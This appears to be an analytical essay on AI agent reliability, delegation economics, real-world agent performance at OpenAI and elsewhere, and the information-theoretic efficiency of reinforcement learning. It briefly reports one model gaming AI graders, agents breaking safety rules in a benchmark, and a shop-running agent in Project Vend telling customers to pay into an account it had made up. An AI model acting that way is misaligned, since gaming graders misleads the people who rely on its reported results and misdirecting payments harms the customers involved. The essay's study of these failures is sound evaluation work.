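Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success would all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the researchers kept only those whose original version at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in earlier testing. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text might do better. The exam doesn't test agents directly, since each question calls for a single answer without tools. Even so, a 3% failure rate on elementary questions would be serious for an agent that has to get hundreds of similar steps right and can't tell which ones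 it got wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents with tools. They drew on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs end in the same result, take similar steps and use similar amounts of resources.
- **Robustness** is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
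- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this does.

The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They had each agent attempt each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

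Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate and broke fewer rules. However, on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. Being able to spot wrong answers would be especially valuable when delegating work, because a user could then check only the doubtful results.

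The small improvement in "reliability" is less alarming than it sounds, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. Their measure of consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. An agent that improves from a 20% to an 80% success rate on every task still scores 0.36, although it fails only a quarter as often. The overall figure also falls when an agent reaches the same correct result by different routes, which an auditor may care about but many users won't. So the study is good evidence that agents remain erratic, but it doesn't show that their failures are as common as before.

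### When delegation pays

The value of a higher success rate depends on what happens when the agent fails. The earlier delegation example assumed that checking catches every failure. Suppose now that it catches only a fraction r of them, and that each undetected failure costs L hours to put right. The expected cost of delegating, in hours of a person's time, is:

d + c + (1 − p) × [rT + (1 − r)L]

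Suppose a task takes four hours by hand (T), 15 minutes to describe (d) and 45 minutes to check (c). As before, p is the agent's success rate. The check catches 80% of failures, and the loss from an undetected error (L) is 20 hours in one case and 200 in another. Without a check, the expected total time is d + (1 − p)L. Delegation is worthwhile if the total is below four hours, assuming the person would have made no serious errors.

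| Arrangement | Cost at 50% success | Cost at 90% success | Success rate needed to break even | 50% horizon needed, if hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, error costs 20 h | 4.6 h | 1.7 h | 58% | 5 h |
| Unchecked, error costs 20 h | 10.3 h | 2.3 h | 81% | 13 h |
| Checked, error costs 200 h | 22.6 h | 5.3 h | 93% | 39 h |
| Unchecked, error costs 200 h | 100.3 h | 20.3 h | 98% | 146 h |

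At a 50% success rate, delegation loses time in every row. At 90%, if errors waste little time, delegation cuts the time needed by 57% with a check and by 44% without one. If errors waste a lot of time, it is worse than doing the work by hand, even with a check. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

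The last column gives the 50% horizon that the half-life model implies for each required success rate on this four-hour task. An agent that works unchecked where errors have serious consequences would need a 50% horizon of nearly four working weeks. Measured 80% horizons are mostly shorter than the model predicts, so the highest success rates may require even longer 50% horizons.

If a program can recognize a success, retrying is a cheap way to make up for a low success rate, but it gets expensive as tasks get longer. In the half-life model, an agent needs an average of two attempts per success at its 50% horizon, 32 at five times that length and 1,024 at ten times. *Agent economics* points out that the cost of human work grows only in proportion to the length of the task, so cheaper computing does little to increase the length of task that agents can do economically. Halving the price of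 an attempt adds only one half-life to that length.

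## How do agents fare in real work?

In a November 2026 account of its own work, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Both estimates count only successes without human intervention. Progress was fast, but it started from a much lower level than benchmarks would suggest. In February, METR had estimated that the best model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about twelve hours.

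### Research tasks at OpenAI

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table gives OpenAI's estimates for August 1 to October 18.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

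Some of this spread may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment. But agents do worst at writing software, which most benchmarks of long tasks contain. Code for a company's serving system has to fit a large body of existing software that only the company's engineers know well.

OpenAI has no automatic test for most of the tasks its researchers hand over to agents. In its first report, in September, it said it had used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that judges whether tasks succeeded. The analysis grouped tasks by how long a person would take, as estimated, and left out any task whose outcome was uncertain. These exclusions could bias the success rates in either direction, because researchers may leave little trace whether they drop a bad result or use a good one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates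 Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they are not a direct continuation of the September series.

An AI classifier may also rate work too highly. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. Checking actual outcomes limits this problem, but only if they show whether the work was good.

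The rates also exclude tasks that agents complete with human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, a 35% success rate without intervention would correspond to more than 70% if interventions were allowed. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

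OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents are useful. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. More than two thirds of researchers regularly had at least four agents running at once. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. When a researcher runs several agents, one agent's failure does less harm because the others keep working.

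The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. So much of the human work has moved to checking. For example, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that the day after OpenAI released a set of mathematics results from an internal model in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

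Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by human time, so it measures something different from OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that people chose to delegate.

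### An 80% horizon of sixteen minutes?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He writes that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

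Naam compares these with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon tended to double with about every five points on the index, so the index can be used to guess the horizons of newer models. The guesses are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its 16 minutes, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its nine minutes. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100.

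Extrapolation explains only part of the gap, because even the 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview is roughly 12 to 15 times OpenAI's figure. Naam gives the measured horizon as four hours, and Blockchain.News gives it as about three.

A rough calculation shows how the 80% figure can be so low even though agents complete nearly half of much longer tasks. The calculation assumes that METR's logistic curve passes through both of OpenAI's success rates for a given month, and it places each band of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours).

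| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation doesn't adjust for bad requests. In the October data, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks, and the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes. If the 35% were 34% or 36%, the 80% horizon would be 20 or 13 minutes respectively, while the 50% horizon would change by only about three minutes.

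Several differences between METR's tasks and OpenAI's could produce the gap Naam describes. The people METR times are new to each project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, adjusting for familiarity alone could shrink the gap from 33 times to about three.

Real requests are also less complete than benchmark tasks. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) studied a simple version of this problem by removing information from the instructions for long tasks. They ran agents on the results to see which omissions mattered, and let the agents ask a simulated user questions. Leading models varied widely in how well they recovered. Some asked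 too many questions, and some misread the answers.

Even a small share of requests that an agent can't complete can greatly reduce its 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail however short they are. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others. On METR's curve with a β of 1, these failures cut the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for them, and Naam says uncertainty about its size doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

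Errors in the estimates of human time have a similar effect. If OpenAI's method mistakes some one-hour tasks for four-hour tasks and vice versa, success will appear to depend less on task length than it does, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. METR at least timed people on many of its tasks.

It is harder to tell which way the choice of tasks biases the results. Researchers may do the easy ten-minute jobs themselves and delegate the awkward ones, which would make agents look worse on short tasks. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that, which would exaggerate the progress. OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what people delegate.

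Naam's most important claim is that the gap is growing. Naam concedes that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five, which agents would close in less than two years at a doubling time of 131 days. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

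The table supports Naam on the 80% horizon, which barely moved. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is similar to METR's trend. Both rates are quite uncertain because there are only two data points per month and the mix of tasks changes. Still, they suggest that agents at OpenAI have become able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR's original study found that agents improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, which is also evidence against the idea that agents are improving much more slowly at real work in general.

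In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's argument in reply to a critic who had used METR's chart, the ECI and another benchmark to argue for very short AI timelines. Naam's argument is convincing as a warning against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over. It is weaker as a forecast, because it relies on the part of the curve that OpenAI's data constrain least.

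### Do agents make developers faster?

Success rates don't show how much time people save. METR measured this in early 2025 by randomly choosing whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Domenic, one of the participants, gives the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 40% longer.

That result is out of date, because the developers used early-2025 tools such as the code editor Cursor, when the best agent's 50% horizon was about an hour. The finding that they misjudged the effect is more lasting. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still thought it had made them 20% faster. The preferences of OpenAI's researchers are therefore weak evidence of how much time agents save, even if they are good evidence that people like using agents.

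METR began a second experiment later in 2025, but some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the estimate of how much AI helps is likely too low. It has also become hard to measure how long a task takes when a developer runs several agents on different things at once.

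The measured speed-up was modest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts it at 6% overall, with effects from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that posts claiming METR had found an 18% boost were misleading, because METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable result. METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but said its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

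Without a control group, researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research organization, asked language models to do this for code that 41 core contributors added to Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when someone contributed, the work would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently, and some of the work may not have been worth the time it would have taken by hand.

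The code also has to be good enough to keep. METR asked the maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in such projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Some changes broke other code or didn't really fix the problem, and others ignored the project's conventions. If that proportion held generally, an agent that scored 60% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change about 30% of the time.

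The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and this was a harsh test because they had only one try. Human contributors often improve their work after a maintainer comments on it, and agents might do the same. But each round of comments takes up the maintainer's time, which delegation is supposed to save.

### Office work, freelance projects and a small shop

Agents have less to check their work against when they do tasks other than software development, because a mistake such as a wrong appointment doesn't produce an error message. ShellBench, a 2026 benchmark of everyday digital tasks, tests agents with emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats, including out-of-date information and phishing attempts. Its makers, who include researchers at Hugging Face, Red Hat and the University of California, Berkeley, drew on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with real agents. They ran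 every task three times under identical conditions.

Leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts at everyday tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts.

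Some failures came from missing something a human assistant would probably notice. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school. In another task, they recommended a duplicate or incorrect bill payment in 40.3% of attempts. About one in ten attempts that otherwise produced the right result broke a safety requirement, so a user who looked only at the result could miss the problem.

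Scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The benchmark didn't cover the companies' own consumer products, which may score differently.

Paid freelance work is a tougher test because the customer wants a finished product. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete, of poor quality or in files that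 didn't open properly. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the result is an early baseline rather than a current estimate.

Running a business is also difficult because mistakes accumulate and other people try to exploit them. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers and answered customers' requests. But it also sold goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and the shop lost money. A second phase later that year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk the agents into bad deals.

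The shop's tasks were all short. A person could set a price or refuse a discount in a minute, so the first shop's losses had little to do with their length. The agent could not reliably tell when a customer's request was against the shop's interests, and it had to make that judgment many times a day.

### Projects of weeks or months

Some agents have completed projects far longer than any of these. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a forecaster who works at METR, mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people had expected and better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

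The compiler illustrates what makes such projects possible. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The finished compiler could build the Linux kernel. The agents had a very precise specification, since C is fully documented, and many existing tests. They could also compare their compiler's behavior with that of GCC, a widely used compiler. Carlini spent much of the effort building tests and an environment to keep the agents on track without supervision.

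Few workplace tasks come with a finished product to copy. Even so, the compiler took far more than two hours of human work, so the low success rates at OpenAI can't be due only to a limit on how long agents can keep working. A long project with a reliable test at every stage can be easier for an agent than an afternoon's task whose purpose only the person who asked for it understands.

Long projects may also be easier to divide up. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* argues that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project, with one building a shop's checkout page while another builds the inventory system. If most large projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would act as managers and assign the work,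 and all would keep detailed records.

Planned Obsolescence doubts that this would work completely. People on a large project benefit from a shared understanding that never gets into the written plans. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers without that understanding could carry out might itself take two months, and would be harder than any of the pieces.

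## How much can a model learn from one success or failure?

If a rollout ends in a single pass-or-fail score, that score carries at most one bit of information, whether the rollout took a minute or a day. During pretraining, a model can get a few bits from every token. Several people have concluded that RL is a very inefficient way to train agents for long tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the comparison into two factors:

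information per unit of computation = samples per unit of computation × information per sample

A sample is a token in pretraining and a rollout in RL. RL yields few samples per unit of compute because a rollout can run to thousands or millions of tokens. Patel's main point is that each rollout usually provides little information as well.

### Labels and scores

In information theory, the less likely an event is, the more one learns when it happens. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-hundred event carries 6.6. In supervised learning, which here includes pretraining, the trainer shows the model the correct answer, or label. If the model had given that answer a probability of p, the label carries −log₂ p bits.

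In RL, the model makes an attempt and finds out only whether it succeeded. A success has probability p and carries −log₂ p bits. A failure has probability 1 − p and carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the entropy of the result, which is the most that a pass-or-fail score can carry on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate (p) | Correct label | Pass-or-fail result, on average | Label divided by result |
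|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits | 92,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 0.081 bits | 82 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 0.081 bits | 0.18 |

Patel illustrates the first row with an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. With a label, the model learns that the answer was "blue" and that it had given "blue" far too little probability. With RL, it tries one word after another and learns only that each one was wrong. It would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of producing "blue" at least once.

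Supervised learning can't provide less information than RL on average, because anyone who knows the right answer can tell whether an attempt was right. It only seems to in the last row because the two columns average over different cases. The label column covers only the case in which the model's favored answer is correct. In the other 1% of cases, the label would provide at least 6.6 bits, and including them raises the label's average to at least RL's 0.081 bits. Labels and results provide the same information if there are only two possible answers, since a wrong guess then reveals the right one, but labels provide more when there are more possible answers.

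On hard tasks, a model learns even less than one bit per attempt. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes training small networks to memorize one number out of N. Networks that saw the number learned it in two episodes, whatever N was. Networks that found out only whether they were right took 19 episodes when N was 10, 129 when it was 100 and 599 when it was 500. If each attempt gave one bit by ruling out half of the remaining candidates, seven attempts would be enough to find a number among 100. But a guess at a single number is right 1% of the time and gives only 0.08 bits, so collecting the necessary 6.6 bits at that rate takes about 80 attempts. The experiment illustrates this arithmetic but provides little evidence about language models, because when its author tried something similar with them, only 3 of 120 runs converged.

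### Very low and very high pass rates

An RL result carries at least half a bit when the pass rate is between 11% and 89%, which covers most of a plot of H(p) against the pass rate. But Patel argues that training doesn't raise the pass rate at a steady speed. Patel reads the scaling laws for language models as implying that going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much computation as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For equal distances on the plot to represent equal amounts of computation, the pass rate therefore has to be on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, running from 1 in 100,000 to 1, the range between 11% and 89% takes up only 18% of the length and comes near the end, when the model is already good at the task.

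The scaling laws probably don't support this. They are power laws, so each tenfold improvement multiplies the computation needed by the same factor, and later improvements take far more computation than earlier ones. If the pass rate grew in proportion to computation, 90% of the computation would go into raising it from 10% to 100%, which includes the range where RL results carry the most information. The laws also describe errors in predicting text, and pass rates on long tasks may not follow them. But Patel's broader point doesn't depend on the plot. On a task that is hard for the model, the pass rate starts very low, and each rollout teaches the model almost nothing until the rate rises.

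In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, the starting model rarely solved the training tasks even in four attempts, so pass-or-fail rewards were too sparse for RL to work. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, then scored each rollout by the fraction of the grader's criteria it met.

Low pass rates also make updates noisy. Suppose a batch contains 100 rollouts of a task with a 1% pass rate. About 37% of batches will contain no success, another 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more. A batch with no success gives no update, and a batch with one success reinforces everything the model did in that rollout, including steps that didn't help. Updates point in the right direction on average, but the update from a single batch may be badly off.

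Trainers can avoid much of this by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Self-play does so automatically in games, because a program playing an equally strong opponent wins about half the time and gets close to a full bit of information from each game.

### Counting bits per token

Ord estimated how many tokens a model processes for each bit it can learn in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from a token at the very start of pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token fairly well, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits.

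Ord's example of RL on long reasoning was DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME mathematics problem. One score per 10,000 tokens or more comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, Ord started from METR's tests of o3. With a budget of about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guessed that a rollout on such a task would produce a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

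| Type of training | Tokens per score | Bits per token, at most | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of its length | | about 3 | |
| RL on short answers | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 times |
| RL on long reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

Rounded to powers of ten, this gives Ord's headline claim that the move to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Ord doesn't derive the lower figure explicitly, but it fits answers of about a thousand tokens. The gap should widen as agents take on longer tasks. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that an agent learning from month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

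Ord's figure of 3 bits is a rough estimate. As a check, Ord notes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. But a parameter can usefully hold much less information than its size in computer memory. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites research that found a capacity of about two bits per parameter, which means GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.2 bits per token. Even that would be 2,000 times as much as RL could provide on long reasoning and 200,000 times as much as it could on long agent tasks.

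A pass-or-fail result carries little information once an agent is dependable. Ord points out in a footnote that it carries a full bit only at a 50% pass rate, and that many practical uses need a rate above 99%. At 99%, a result carries 0.081 bits, so an agent training on million-token tasks would need about 12 million tokens for each bit. At 99.9%, it would need about 88 million. Easier tasks help an agent that nearly always fails, but they make failures even rarer for one that nearly always succeeds, which already has to run many rollouts to find a failure it can learn from.

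All of these figures are upper limits on the information a model receives. A model may learn less, and Ord warns that the method with the higher limit doesn't necessarily teach more. The bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board may carry many bits that are useless to nearly everyone, whereas success or failure is always relevant to the task. Patel likewise observes that nobody can predict how "Bob's favorite color is" should end without knowing Bob, yet pretraining adjusts the model toward whichever color the text gives. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that RL works quickly despite providing few bits mainly because those bits all concern the task.

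### Depth without breadth

Ord thinks RL succeeds by teaching narrow skills deeply. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't play even tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covers the wide range of subjects people write about, so a model that improved in one area tended to improve in many others. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that even the people releasing them didn't know about. Ord conjectures that such surprises will become rarer as RL takes up more of training, and that higher scores on the skills a company trains for will be weaker evidence of its models' other abilities.

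Ord's conjecture doesn't follow from the bit count alone. A few bits could produce a broad improvement if they taught a model something general, such as to check its work. The conjecture would predict the gap that METR found between tasks with automatic scores and tasks that need judgment, but we would expect the same gap if RL simply improved whatever it rewarded, however many bits each reward carried. Separating the two explanations would require varying the amount of information in the reward while keeping the range of tasks the same, then testing the model on other kinds of work.

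### Testing the claim with small adapters

*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, predicts that if RL provides as little information as the bit count suggests, even a very small add-on to a model should have room for all of it. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's original parameters and trains such an add-on, called an adapter. It replaces each weight matrix, W, with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and A and B are matrices with far fewer numbers in total than W. The adapter's rank sets how large A and B are. At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

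Schulman's claim is that policy-gradient training provides O(1) bits per episode, meaning that the limit doesn't grow with the length of the rollout or the size of the model. The proof starts from the update for one rollout, τ:

G = S × Adv, where S = ∇ log p(τ)

S is the direction that makes the rollout more probable, and Adv is the rollout's advantage. The trainer can calculate S from the model and its output without knowing how the task is scored, so information about the scoring can enter G only through the single number Adv. By the data processing inequality, calculation cannot add information, so G contains no more information about the scoring than Adv does. If Adv can take B different values, this is at most log₂ B bits.

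In one experiment, Schulman and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The adapter had nearly ten times as many parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million rollouts, and Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce those results too.

These totals are probably too high. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the debate that followed, considers problems with one correct final answer. A group of K rollouts gives at most K different answers, and at most one of them is correct, so the group has at most K + 1 possible patterns of scores and carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 rollouts, the limit is about 5 bits instead of 32, which reduces the 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The same correction reduces R1-Zero's maximum from 5.3 million bits to about 1.4 million. It doesn't apply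 to tasks such as programming, where many different answers can pass.

Experiments by Thinking Machines supported the prediction. They compared adapters of various ranks with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and searched for the best learning rate for each. In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. In a longer run with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, adapters of different sizes and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves. But in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, which suggests they had run out of capacity.

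In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) devised an adapter that can have as few as one trainable parameter. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

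The adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold 208 bits. The training run had about 90,000 rollouts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, repeated three times), so a limit of one bit per rollout would have allowed about 90,000 bits. The adapter can have kept at most about 0.2% of that, so this limit can't have been what constrained learning here. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs less capacity than supervised fine-tuning because only the features of an answer that affect its score are consistently rewarded, and the rest average out. In supervised fine-tuning, the training signal doesn't distinguish the parts of an example that matter, so the model has to absorb all of them.

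Some of the 15-point gain may reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning, since the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another evaluation in the paper. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether such a small update could teach an agent to run a long project.

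A large gain can take very little information if the model already has most of the ability. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), RL raised a model's accuracy from 41.7% to 75.1%. After RL, 99% of its answers had the word "Okay" after the first blank line. When the researchers forced the base model to start with a cue, its accuracy rose to 77.7% without any RL. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes less than 17 bits. The trained adapters in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) took more information, but still fit into about 7,700 bits for mathematics and 3,400 for code.

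The success of small adapters is weaker evidence for the bit count than it seems, because they might also suffice when the reward carries more information. Gernitis tested this in a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* The project trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics with one score per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token, where a stronger model supplied the per-token scores. Rank-1 adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning with each type of reward. Gernitis concluded that the adapter size needed depends on how stable training is rather than on the bit count.

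That conclusion is too strong, because the runs were very short. Each had 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters and could hold about two million bits, at two bits per parameter. Even a reward that carried one bit per token would barely have filled it. But Gernitis is right that stability matters. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that high-rank adapters, which can hold the most information, could suddenly collapse during RL under its training settings. So an adapter may fail for reasons unrelated to how much information it can hold.

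### Rare successes and denser rewards

Schulman's claim started an argument on Twitter, which *sft v rl* summarizes. The researcher Rishabh Agarwal objected that a success the model had one chance in a million of finding should change it more than a success it had one chance in ten of finding. He is right, since the first carries 19.9 bits by the formulas and the second 3.3. But the model needs about a million attempts to find the first, and the average over all of them is about 0.00002 bits per attempt. Schulman is therefore right about how much information an average rollout provides, even though a model could learn much more from a rare success.

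Standard algorithms also make poor use of rare successes. If the baseline is simply the pass rate, the one-in-a-million success has an advantage of almost 1 and the one-in-ten success has an advantage of 0.9, so the first gets hardly any extra weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps, although a group has to be large to contain such a rare success at all. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. The gradient is then:

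∇ log p = ∇p / p

Dividing by p gives more weight to tasks on which success is rare, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The resulting gradient equals ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …, and ordinary RL uses only the first term. The later terms matter most when p is small. This weighting makes better use of the successes that the model finds, but it can't create any if every attempt fails.

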